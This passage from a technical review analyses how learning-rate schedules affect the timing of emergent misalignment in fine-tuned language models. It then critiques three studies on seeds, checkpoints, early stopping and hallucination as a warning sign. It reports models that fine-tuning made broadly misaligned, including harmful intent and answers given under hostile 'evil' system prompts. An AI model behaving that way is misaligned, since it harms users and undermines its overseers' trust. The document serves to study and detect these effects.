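At a constant learning rate, $Z(t)$ is the step number, and the behaviour rate is halfway through its rise at step 120. We take that halfway point as the onset, so under any other schedule the onset comes when $Z(t)$ reaches 120.

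During a linear warmup of $W$ steps, the learning rate averages half its peak, so afterwards $Z(t) = t - W/2$. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) uses the same formula to compare warmups in pretraining. If the rate instead starts at its peak and decays linearly to zero over $T$ steps, then $Z(t) = t - t^2/(2T)$, which reaches $T/2$ at the last step.

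| Schedule | Onset | Width of the rise | Behaviour rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 300 steps | step 120 | 26 steps | 30% |
| 5-step warmup, then constant, 300 steps | step 122 | 26 steps | 30% |
| 80-step warmup, then constant, 300 steps | step 160 | 26 steps | 30% |
| Linear decay to zero, 300 steps | step 166 | 61 steps | 30% |
| Linear decay to zero, 240 steps | step 240 | unfinished | 15.5% |
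| Linear decay to zero, 200 steps | never | – | 2% |

The 240-step run is the most misleading. Its behaviour rate is 14.5% at step 220 and 15.5% at step 240, a difference of less than one standard error with 400 answers. A researcher would probably conclude that the model had settled at about 15%, when it was only halfway through its rise and the steps had become too small for the rise to continue. In the 200-step run, the model appears never to acquire the behaviour, but another 20 steps at the peak learning rate would bring it to onset.

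Under a decaying schedule, a run planned for fewer steps can end with a different behaviour rate from a longer run stopped at the same step. The behaviour rate is 27% at step 200 of the 300-step decaying run, but 2% at the end of the run planned for 200 steps. Early stopping, which avoided emergent misalignment in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's cases, means keeping an earlier checkpoint from the same run. A researcher who instead retrains with fewer steps also changes the schedule.

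Decay also weakens the effect of warmup. If the rate falls linearly after warmup and reaches zero at step 300, lengthening warmup from 5 to 80 steps delays the onset by 18 steps, from step 167 to step 185. The delay is 38 steps if the rate stays constant after warmup. Under decay, the rate peaks later with the longer warmup and is then higher at every step than it would be with the shorter one, which partly offsets the slower start.

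### How much sharpness a schedule can add

A learning-rate schedule can make a steady change look like a transition. Suppose a behaviour rate climbs in direct proportion to the cumulative learning rate. With a constant learning rate, its curve is a straight line. With an 80-step warmup and linear decay to zero at step 300, the curve starts flat, steepens and flattens again. But the middle 80% of the rise still takes 170 steps, which is much too gradual to be mistaken for the invented run's 26-step rise.

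If behaviour depends only on the cumulative learning rate, no schedule can produce a rise in fewer steps than a constant rate equal to the schedule's peak. Each step adds at most the peak rate to the total, so a rise that takes 26 steps at the peak rate takes at least 26 steps under the schedule.

The schedule can still make the rise coincide with a change in the learning rate that didn't trigger it. A behaviour that needs the equivalent of 40 steps at the peak rate would appear at step 80 under an 80-step warmup, exactly when the rate reaches its peak. With a 5-step warmup, the same behaviour would appear near step 42, long after the rate has reached its peak.

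Schedules that lower the learning rate and raise it again can mislead in the same way. If the invented run used two cosine cycles of 150 steps, each falling from the peak learning rate to zero, its behaviour rate would be about 1% at the restart at step 150, and most of the rise would happen between steps 183 and 219. The restart would look like the cause of the rise, although it only allowed the model to continue changing.

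### When equal sums give different models

The cumulative-rate assumption comes from treating training as continuous motion down the slope of the loss. If every step is small, the weights after $t$ steps are close to where continuous motion would take them after a time equal to the sum of the learning rates over those steps. Some pretraining studies use this idea to predict loss curves, including *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which tested it with Adam, a brief warmup and cosine decay. The loss followed the predicted pattern when plotted against the summed rate, except in runs whose learning rate was too large late in training.

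Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, compared pretraining runs whose learning rates, summed over all steps, were equal. The final losses were similar, but runs whose rate had decayed reached a lower loss than constant-rate runs, by a margin too large to ignore. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) likewise models the loss as one part that depends only on the sum plus a gradient-noise term that depends on the schedule.

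The assumption fails for large steps even without noise. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta h$. One full step and two half-sized steps have the same cumulative learning rate. If $\eta h = 0.02$, both leave about 98% of the error. If $\eta h = 1.9$, the full step overshoots and leaves 90% of the error on the other side of the minimum, while the two half-sized steps leave 0.25%.

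Under Adam, the assumption also depends on how noisy the gradients are. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, work through a simplified case with a constant average gradient $\bar g$ and much larger random noise of size $\sigma$. They use RMSprop, which rescales gradients as Adam does but has no momentum. Starting from zero, the weights after $k$ steps are distributed approximately as

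$$\theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{k\eta}{\sigma}\,\bar g,\; k\eta^2 I\right).$$

The average movement grows with the cumulative learning rate $k\eta$, but the variance around it grows with the sum of the squared rates. In this approximation, 480 steps at a quarter of the rate give the same average movement as 120 steps at the full rate, with half the random spread. If a behaviour depends on that random movement, its onset will occur at different cumulative rates for different learning rates. This is less of a problem for the schedules in the table that reach onset within 166 steps, because they have the same peak rate and their random spreads at onset differ by at most 13%.

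The noise term also limits comparisons between batch sizes. Quadrupling the batch halves $\sigma$, so the same cumulative learning rate moves the weights twice as far on average. An onset measured at 120 peak-rate steps therefore holds only for the batch size used in that run.

The assumption can also fail because Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, and the number of steps this average covers doesn't depend on the learning rate. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it covers roughly 1,000 steps, more than the whole invented run. If the first gradient were ten times larger than the rest, steps would still be 28% smaller at step 100 than without that spike. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that gradients can spike like this early in training at high learning rates. A run with too little warmup could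 therefore move more slowly than its cumulative learning rate suggests, which would narrow the predicted gap between onsets at steps 122 and 160.

The structure of a LoRA adapter doesn't by itself break the assumption. The analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that the adapter's effect can still depend only on the cumulative rate, even though the two aren't proportional.

### What warmup does

Kalra and Barkeshli trained image networks and small language models from scratch with many combinations of warmup length and target learning rate. They found that warmup helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher target rate. Except near the rates at which training failed, final performance depended mostly on the target rate and only slightly on warmup length.

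Their explanation involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In plain gradient descent, training becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds two divided by the sharpness. The loss then jumps, the sharpness falls abruptly, and training recovers if the rate isn't too high. A gradual warmup lets the sharpness fall on its own or through several smaller jumps in the loss. Under Adam, the relevant curvature accounts for the rescaling of the gradients. It starts very high and falls early in training, so warmup avoids large steps when training is least stable.

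Such an instability is one way a schedule could cause a sharp behavioural change. The change would be real and happen within a few steps, but its timing would depend on when the learning rate crossed the limit. A spike in the training loss just before onset would be a reason to suspect this. Kalra and Barkeshli didn't measure behaviours of this kind, and a LoRA run starts from a trained model with an adapter that initially does nothing. We therefore can't infer from their results whether these jumps occur at ordinary fine-tuning rates.

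Topollai and Choromanska found that warmup length mattered more in language models of 60 to 350 million parameters. At low peak learning rates, little or no warmup was enough. At high peak rates, a run with a longer warmup could start with a higher loss than a run with a shorter one and end with a lower loss. The two loss curves crossed after both warmups had finished. The best runs they tested spent between 23% and 39% of their 128,000 steps on warmup. Warmup can therefore have a lasting effect on the course of training as well as delaying it. Treating warmup as a simple delay of $W/2$ steps is most plausible at conservative learning rates.

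### What decay does

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, divide pretraining into an early phase, in which the model moves away from its starting point, and a later one, in which gradient noise limits progress. A high learning rate helps in the early phase and a lower one averages out the noise in the later phase, but the model almost stops moving as the rate nears zero. In the invented run with linear decay over 300 steps, the last 30 steps contribute only 1% of the cumulative learning rate, so a flat behaviour rate over those steps is very weak evidence that the model has settled.

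Decay can also make the loss fall quickly. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter language model for 26,400 steps, at a constant learning rate after a short warmup, then lowered the rate to zero over another 6,600. The loss on unseen text fell slowly until decay began, then dropped steeply. When they tried other decay shapes, the loss curve roughly followed the learning rate curve.

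If a behaviour appears when the loss reaches a certain level, it could therefore appear soon after decay begins, whichever step that is. This would be a real change in the model, and it could be sharper than the cumulative-rate calculation allows. But a paper that reported only the step number would leave out what determined the timing.

The same effect could make the estimate of step 166 too late. By that step, the decaying run's learning rate has fallen to 45% of its peak. Going by Luo and colleagues' results, its loss should be lower than that of a constant-rate run with the same cumulative rate, so a behaviour that follows the loss would appear somewhat earlier than step 166. However, those results come from pretraining runs of thousands of steps, and a short fine-tuning run may have less noise to average out.

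Decay also affects how much repeated runs differ. Dremov and colleagues repeated the decay phase from the same model with different data orders. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer produced more varied models. The spread in onset measured under one schedule may therefore not predict the spread under another well.

### Schedules and emergent misalignment

The financial-advice experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026 tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could let a model learn the same narrow task with less broad misalignment. The runs lasted about 300 steps. Some used cosine decay, with or without restarts, after warmups of 5, 30 or 80 steps. Others used a 5-step warmup and one of three cyclic schedules, which repeatedly raise and lower the rate. The loss curves of the cosine runs differed early on but eventually converged. Cyclic runs with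 the same learning rate had very similar loss curves.

On the 24 standard questions for emergent misalignment, the largest score advantage of any run over one with a higher loss was about 16 points. That advantage fell to about 2 points on 320 harmful prompts, a case of selection bias mentioned earlier.

This is good evidence that none of these schedules gave a substantially better trade-off between loss and misalignment for this model and dataset, but it doesn't show when misalignment began. A long warmup could delay both learning and misalignment by 40 steps without changing the misalignment score at a given loss. Finding the step at which misalignment began in the runs with 5, 30 and 80 warmup steps would test for such a delay.

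*BLOCK-EM* replaces linear decay with a constant rate at half the peak, which keeps the cumulative learning rate over one pass the same. With 5,900 examples in batches of 64, one pass takes about 92 steps, and the learning rates add up to about 0.0035 under both schedules. But the decaying schedule reaches half of that sum by step 27, and the constant one by step 46. If onset came at half the sum, it would come 19 steps later under the constant schedule, a fifth of the pass.

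The two models may also differ at the end of the pass, because only one has benefited from learning-rate decay. This doesn't undermine the study's conclusions, which don't rely on comparing the two schedules over the first pass.

A short run can miss misalignment that returns with more training. *BLOCK-EM* penalises changes in a small set of internal features that drive misalignment. After one pass with a penalty strength of 1,000, 21% of answers were misaligned, compared with 40% without the penalty. After two passes, the rate was about 32%, even with a penalty strength of 3,000. Misalignment returned gradually over further passes. The learning rate was constant throughout those runs, so neither a restart nor the start of decay can explain the return.

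### Four controls

Researchers can find out what determines the timing of the onset by predicting how a change to the schedule would move it, then making the change and checking the result. The table gives the predictions for the invented run. The last column assumes that the onset is tied to a feature of the schedule, such as the end of warmup or a fixed fraction of the decay.

| Change | If cumulative rate sets the onset | If the step count sets it | If a feature of the schedule sets it |
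|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 300-step linear decay with a constant rate | moves from 166 to 120 | stays at 166 | disappears |
| Lengthen warmup from 5 to 80 steps, then hold the rate constant | moves from 122 to 160 | stays at 122 | moves to 197 |
| Extend linear decay from 300 to 600 steps | moves from 166 to 135 | stays at 166 | moves to 332 |
| Branch from step 90 of a constant-rate run and halve the rate | moves from 120 to 150 | stays at 120 | comes soon after step 90 |

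A run without warmup or decay keeps the learning rate the same at every step. If the behaviour still rises sharply, the rise can occur without a changing learning rate. If the behaviour appears only at the constant rate, the small updates late in the decaying run probably hid it. If it appears only with decay, the fall in the rate probably helped cause it. Thinking Machines used constant rates without warmup or decay for its LoRA experiments, so this control is practical.

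Holding the rate constant at the old peak also doubles the cumulative learning rate compared with linear decay to zero. A second constant run at half the peak, as in *BLOCK-EM*, keeps the total the same as under decay. For the invented run, this half-rate version would put onset at step 240, so a researcher who used only this version would see a later onset, while the full-rate version shows an earlier one. Both shifts are consistent with the cumulative-rate assumption.

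Lengthening the warmup by 75 steps can help distinguish three explanations for when a sudden change begins, most clearly if the learning rate stays constant after warmup. If the onset moves by about 38 steps, half the added warmup, this supports the explanation that timing depends on the cumulative learning rate. If it moves by the full 75 steps, reaching the peak rate may have triggered the change, and the training loss should be checked for instability. If it doesn't move, the timing depends more on the data the model has seen. With a standard deviation of 30 steps between seeds, detecting a 38-step shift 80% of the time takes about 11 unpaired runs per condition.

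Stretching a decaying schedule over a longer run keeps the learning rate higher at every step, so an onset that depends on the cumulative rate should come earlier. An onset that stays at the same fraction of the run suggests that it depends on the shape of the schedule. The longer run should use the same batches in the same order for the first 300 steps, and new examples after that if possible. Otherwise a change in data order or extra passes over old examples could also move the onset. If a behaviour appears only in the longer run, the shorter one was probably censored, meaning that it ended before the onset.

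Researchers can save the constant-rate run before onset, at step 90, when the behaviour rate is still below 3%, and start several branches from that checkpoint. One branch keeps the original learning rate, another halves it, and a third starts decaying it at once. The branches share the same history, so any difference between them comes from what happened after step 90. Researchers must restore Adam's running averages as well as the weights, because resetting the optimiser would change the size of the next updates.

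If onset comes earlier in the decaying branch than in the constant-rate one, that would suggest decay itself plays a role, since the decaying branch accumulates learning rate more slowly. If the decaying branch ends without reaching onset, the cumulative-rate explanation predicts that five more steps at the peak rate should bring it there. This is because decay over 50 steps adds the equivalent of only 25 peak-rate steps, which brings the total to 115 and the behaviour rate to about 10%.

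Running several branches at the original learning rate with different data orders can also show how much the first 90 steps determine when the change occurs. If all the branches change near step 120, the first 90 steps had largely determined the timing. If their onsets vary as much as those of independent runs, the later data order matters more. Branches from one checkpoint can't replace new seeds, though, because they all inherit whatever was unusual about that run's first 90 steps.

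## Emergent misalignment tested across seeds and checkpoints

Three studies from 2026 tested parts of the claim that fine-tuning produces sudden, repeatable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein compared many models under two seeds. Rao and colleagues trained one model on bad and good advice in turn. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu evaluated a smaller model after every second training step. None tested all four of the claim's premises: that the behaviour changed, that it changed quickly, that the change recurs, and that the schedule, the measure or a surface feature of the data didn't produce it.

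| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Rao and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 open models and GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Bad data | Insecure code, medical advice | Financial advice | Medical and mathematical answers |
| Length of a run | 43 steps | About 700 steps per phase | About 420 or 560 steps |
| Examples per step | 128 | About 8 | About 18, if each run was one pass |
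| Stated spacing of evaluations | 5 steps | Unclear | 2 steps |
| Runs per recipe | 2 for code, 1 listed for medical advice | No repeats reported | No repeats reported |

### Twelve open models under two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained controls on secure code. A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They counted an insecure-code model as emergently misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than its control's.

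By that rule, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned under both seeds, three other models under only one, and six under neither. The twelfth model has a result for only one seed. Seven of the 23 comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The first premise therefore holds for at least some models when tested against a proper control.

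The count of two in twelve is less reliable, because the result of a significance test depends on noise as well as on the size of the gap.

| Model | Gap under seed 100 | Gap under seed 200 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | Misaligned under both |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | Misaligned under both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | Misaligned under one |
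| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | Misaligned under one |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | Misaligned under one |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | Not misaligned |

Schreiber and Goldstein report an effect for Qwen3-235B, with a gap of 1.02, but none for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with a larger gap of 1.34. The DeepSeek p-value of .205 is surprisingly high for a test with 720 completions per model. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with that many completions the standard error of the gap would be at most about 0.26, and 1.34 would be at least five standard errors from zero. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1.06, which means at least one of the two models compared in the test had no more than about 45 usable completions. The likely reason is that Schreiber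 and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge labelled as code, which a model trained on code may produce often.

The same calculation applies to GPT-OSS-20B, one of the six models classed as unaffected. Its gap under seed 200 was −0.48, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to +1.6, so the test couldn't rule out an effect as large as Qwen3-235B's. The intervals for the other five exclude gaps larger than about one point, so "not misaligned" is a more informative result for those models.

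It is also unclear whether the three models in the middle of the table respond differently to different seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two gaps differ by 0.95, or 0.7 standard errors. For the other two, the difference is between 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, assuming both runs were equally noisy. A gap that is significant with one seed but not with the other doesn't show that the seed mattered. The two seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where the gaps have opposite signs and differ by 2.8 standard errors, yet this model counts as a consistent negative.

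On the third premise, the study shows that the final effect recurred once in two very large models. By the bound given earlier, two successes out of two are compatible with a recipe that works only 22% of the time. The evidence that the effect is not universal is stronger, since several smaller models showed little or no effect on either attempt. Nadaf accepts the result as a limit on how common the phenomenon is, and cites an earlier study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%.

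Schreiber and Goldstein also had a second model score 100 completions to check whether the choice of judge mattered. In that sample, both judges gave the insecure-code completions the *higher* average alignment score, probably because the sample was deliberately chosen to balance high and low scores across several models. The two judges agreed moderately well on how individual answers ranked, but this sample can't be used to determine whether the same models would count as misaligned under another judge.

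### When "not significant" counts as safe

To find out when misalignment began, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the final checkpoint to the latest one where the comparison with the control gave a p-value of at least .05, which they called safe. For insecure code, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at their last safe checkpoint, measured on held-out code.

A non-significant gap may be zero or too small for the test to detect. The final result for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base under seed 200 implies a standard error of about 0.9. If earlier checkpoints were equally noisy, a gap had to reach about 1.7 points, three quarters of the final gap of 2.29, to count as misalignment. The last checkpoint classed as safe for this model was step 36 of 40, but the model may have changed earlier without the test being precise enough to detect it.

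Under this rule, sampling fewer answers makes each comparison less likely to reach significance, so more checkpoints pass as safe and early stopping appears to work better.

Searching backwards for the latest non-significant checkpoint adds a second bias in the same direction. Suppose a model becomes misaligned just after step 12, and the test detects the gap 80% of the time at each later checkpoint. With evaluations every four steps, there are six checkpoints between then and the final one. The chance that the test misses the gap at one or more of them is 74%, and the latest checkpoint with a miss would be labelled safe. DeepSeek-V3.1 is largely unaffected because its gap was so large, and it also has the earliest safe checkpoint, step 8 under both seeds.

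Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help when a checkpoint is labelled safe because its result wasn't significant. The correction guards against false discoveries by making significance harder to reach, so more checkpoints would be labelled safe. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't correct their checkpoint search, but they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to their 23 final comparisons and report that six remained significant. The p-values they list would leave seven, because the weakest of the seven, .010, is below its threshold of .015. Holm's stricter method would leave six. With either six or seven, the same two models remain misaligned under both seeds.

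A better rule would be for the researchers to set the largest gap they would tolerate, and call a checkpoint safe only if they can rule out a larger one. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points per completion, so with 720 completions from each model, the standard error of the gap is about 0.12. With a tolerance of half a point and a one-sided 95% limit, the measured gap would have to be below 0.3. Under this rule, more completions would make it easier to show that a safe checkpoint is safe. The researchers should also test the chosen checkpoint on new completions, since searching across checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance.

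Models that answer ordinary questions safely may not stay safe under other prompts either. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models hostile system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. Under one labelled "evil", early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure-code control and 74% after full training. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to its fully trained version. Under three such prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the control. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B.

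### How much the timing varied

The paper describes misalignment as emerging late in training, where "late" refers to how much of the task the model had learned. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% and 100% of its task performance by step 8, a fifth of the way through training. Across the seven misaligned runs, the last safe step was on average step 21, only about halfway through.

It is hard to tell how far apart the evaluations were. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, about eight in each run. But the safe steps they list for insecure code are 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36, all multiples of four, and other tables include steps 1, 2, 3 and 31. Checkpoints at every fourth step, with extra ones at the start, would fit nearly all of these, but then each run would have had at least ten. The spacing matters for the second premise because a gap of four or five steps is about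 a tenth of the run. Their plotted curve for DeepSeek-V3.1 under seed 100 stays near zero until step 8 and then worsens sharply, which is good evidence that this run's change wasn't spread evenly over training. They don't report how many steps the change took, and this is the only run whose alignment curve they plot in the main text.

Schreiber and Goldstein's safe steps are still the best available evidence on how much the timing of misalignment varies between seeds. Only two models became misaligned under both seeds. However, they also recorded when truthfulness fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, which adds four more pairs to compare.

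| Behaviour and model | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Misalignment, Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
| Untruthfulness, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 | 8 |
| Untruthfulness, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 20 | 3 |
| Untruthfulness, Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 32 |
| Untruthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 20 |

The pooled standard deviation between seeds across the six pairs is about nine steps, a fifth of the run. Part of that comes from the noisy rule for dating the change. But the table omits models that changed under only one seed, and including them as right-censored would increase the spread. A stopping point taken from one pilot run would therefore be a risky guide to the next, except perhaps for DeepSeek-V3.1.

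The seed also affects which of two patterns described by Schreiber and Goldstein a run follows. In some runs the model masters the narrow task before it becomes untruthful, so early stopping works. In others, both happen together and no stopping point separates them. Their examples of the second pattern are DeepSeek-V3.1-Base under seed 200 and Llama-3.1-70B under seed 100. Under the other seed, DeepSeek was still truthful after learning 100% of the task, and Llama after learning 93%. If these timings are right, the pattern depends on the individual run rather than the model, and nobody could predict it from a single trial.

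### Medical advice and the GPT-4o result

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, including the 4-billion-parameter one. The last safe checkpoint fell between steps 1 and 4 for 11 of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. By the last safe checkpoint, the models had completed an average of 38.6% of the fall in their training loss, though misalignment appeared within roughly the first tenth of the training steps.

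The paper lists only one medical run per model, and it measures learning in those runs by the fall in loss, whereas the code experiment tested models on held-out code. Loss can keep falling while a model refines its wording, so 90% of the loss reduction may be a stricter requirement than 90% of task performance. This could make early stopping look worse for medical advice than it would if learning were measured by task performance. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since two of the models had completed only about 5% of their loss reduction at the last safe checkpoint.

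The medical data also overlaps with one of the benchmark's eight categories, human safety and welfare, so part of the early change may be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to new subjects.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't look for a stopping point in GPT-4o. They tried to imitate checkpoints by splitting the data and fine-tuning on one part after another, for instance 100 examples at a time. Small parts produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the transition. Even well-chosen parts might not have reproduced the original run. A hundred examples is less than one batch in the open-model experiments, and if each job restarts the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, the model is trained in several short runs instead of one long one.

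Instead, they trained GPT-4o once more at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance, and its gap from the control fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, a reduction of 76.5%. This suggests that the default setting trains far beyond what the task requires. But the slower model would probably still count as misaligned by the study's definition, because with 720 completions per model, 0.56 is more than four standard errors from zero. The reduction may also be smaller than 76.5%, because elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o's gap on the same benchmark as 13.4 points out of 100. If that is 1.34 on the ten-point scale, the reduction is 58%.

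The paper estimates that checkpoint access would have avoided 95% to 100% of GPT-4o's misalignment, but states that it extrapolated this figure from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The experiment compared finished models, so it does not show when GPT-4o changed or how quickly.

### Three rounds of financial advice

Rao and colleagues asked whether misalignment is as easy to reverse as to produce. They used GPT-4o to help write safe counterparts to 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, then trained Qwen2.5-14B in three phases, in either risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe order. Misalignment rose strongly once training on risky advice began. The order that starts with safe advice provides a partial control, because the model is trained on good answers to the same questions before it is trained on bad ones.

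The paper describes saving a checkpoint every five steps and evaluating "every 25th checkpoint". Taken literally, that is one evaluation every 125 steps, or five in a phase of about 700 steps. If it means every 25 steps, there were about 28. The paper also reports results after only five steps of retraining, so some evaluations must have been closer together. Because the spacing is unclear, the curves can't establish how long the initial rise lasted.

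The study's main contribution is to the fourth premise. Rao and colleagues concluded that the model's recovery after only 40 examples of safe advice, described earlier, was largely due to the greater length of their safe answers. The result had seemed consistent with other findings that recovery is easy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for instance, reports that a few hundred benign samples restore alignment.

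Answer length could affect the result in at least two ways. A long answer contains more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may provide several times as much training as 40 short ones. The model may also learn to give long answers, which have more room for the qualifications that keep a judge's score above the cut-off. To separate length from content, researchers could train on short and long versions of both the safe and the risky advice. If long risky answers also lowered the misalignment rate, the apparent recovery would be at least partly due to style.

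The evidence for the correction is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled, but the discussion of the matched data mainly reports that misalignment became possible again, and it gives no rates for the two versions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the strength of the effect changes significantly with the format of the training data, which gives some independent support to the general concern. Neither Schreiber and Goldstein nor Park and colleagues report matching the lengths of their good and bad answers.

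Rao and colleagues also looked for a transition inside the adapter. As they describe it, earlier work by Turner and colleagues had found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes using a rank-1 adapter. To look for the same sign, they compared the adapter's weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps before and after:

$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right).$$

If the weights move in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. If the weights go back the way they came, $c_t$ is +1. When the movement is mostly random, the differences are unrelated and $c_t$ is near zero, so a rise in $c_t$ can also mean that learning has slowed. To limit this problem, Rao and colleagues left out steps where the weights had moved very little.

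This measure jumped near step 200 in the run with the rank-1 adapter, but the behaviour curve that showed no matching change came from the run with the rank-32 adapter. Those runs differed in several other settings too, so even a real transition wouldn't necessarily have occurred at the same step in both. The better evidence against the signal is that the jump didn't recur in later phases of the rank-1 run.

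Gradients in the rank-32 run also spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues dismiss that spike as spurious. Two runs with different settings would be unlikely to reach the same internal transition at the same step, but they could easily process the same unusual batch there if they shared a data order. Reshuffling the examples would test that explanation. Rao and colleagues don't mention seeds, so there is no evidence that the jump, the rise in misalignment or the recovery would recur at the same point in a repeat run.

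### An evaluation every two steps

Park and colleagues measured "hallucination" (a tendency to invent facts) and "evil" (an intention to harm) in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on medical or mathematical answers that were normal, mildly bad or strongly bad. They ran each of the six combinations once, with 210 to 281 checkpoints per run, spaced two steps apart.

The scoring handles the threshold problem well because it has no cut-off that could turn a small shift into a large one. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates each answer from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 60% of its probability on 0 and 40% on 50, the answer scores 20.

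On medical data, they date the onset of harmful intent to steps 14 to 16. By step 20 the score was 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one, while the runs on normal data stayed near zero. This supports the first two premises for these runs. Most of the rise took about six steps, roughly 1% of training, and included two or three checkpoints. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* nevertheless describes misalignment as evolving gradually. The change can reasonably be called either sudden or gradual, because the scores pass through intermediate values but do so in a very small part of the run.

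The change occurs at nearly the same point in the mild and strong runs, but these runs aren't repeats with new seeds. If they used the same seed and question order, they would have shared much of the randomness that affects timing.

A short warmup could also have affected when the change began. Park and colleagues don't report the warmup length, the learning rate or the adapter's rank. If warmup took 3% of a 560-step run, it would have ended at step 17, right after the reported onset. The longer-warmup control described earlier would show whether warmup affects the timing.

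Park and colleagues' slides put the onset of harmful intent in the mathematical runs at steps 160 to 186, but the score stayed below 0.75 out of 100. They don't state the rule they used to date the onset. The abstract describes the same runs as showing no emergence of malicious behaviour, which is the more sensible conclusion. For an analysis of onset times, both bad-data runs are right-censored, and treating step 160 as a real onset would record a late effect where none was observed.

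### The reported lead of hallucination

Park and colleagues report that hallucination precedes harmful intent by 18 to 22 checkpoints in medical training, and suggest monitoring hallucination as an early warning. At two steps per checkpoint, that lead would be 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets and peaks they report imply a shorter one. Hallucination rose from step 2 and harmful intent from steps 14 to 16, a lead of 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. They place the hallucination peak between checkpoints 10 and 30 and the harmful intent peak between 15 and 40, so the midpoints of these ranges are about seven checkpoints apart. Even if "checkpoints" were a slip for "steps", 18 to 22 would be too many.

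A lead of about 12 steps could still be useful, but its starting point is uncertain. Step 2 is the first checkpoint after training begins, so the rise could have started at any time up to then, or the untrained model might already have scored above whatever threshold was used. The hallucination curve also peaked higher, near 95 compared with about 40 for harmful intent, which would make it cross a fixed threshold sooner, but for rises this steep that accounts for only a step or two of the lead.

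Hallucination did not reliably predict harmful intent across the two subjects. It rose above 60 with both medical and mathematical data, but harmful intent followed only with the medical data. The rise may be better understood as a sign that the model has learned its task, because bad medical and mathematical answers are full of false statements.

### Why the studies disagree

The reported onset of misalignment ranges from the first few steps to near the end of training, but it varies much less among studies that used similar data. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs changed within about four steps, and Park and colleagues' within about 15. If Schreiber and Goldstein used batches of 128, as they did for code, their four steps covered 512 examples, compared with about 270 in Park and colleagues' 15 steps. On that assumption, a few hundred pieces of bad medical advice were enough in both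 studies, even though the step numbers differ fourfold. Without the learning rates, nobody can tell whether the number of examples or the cumulative learning rate is the better scale for comparing them.

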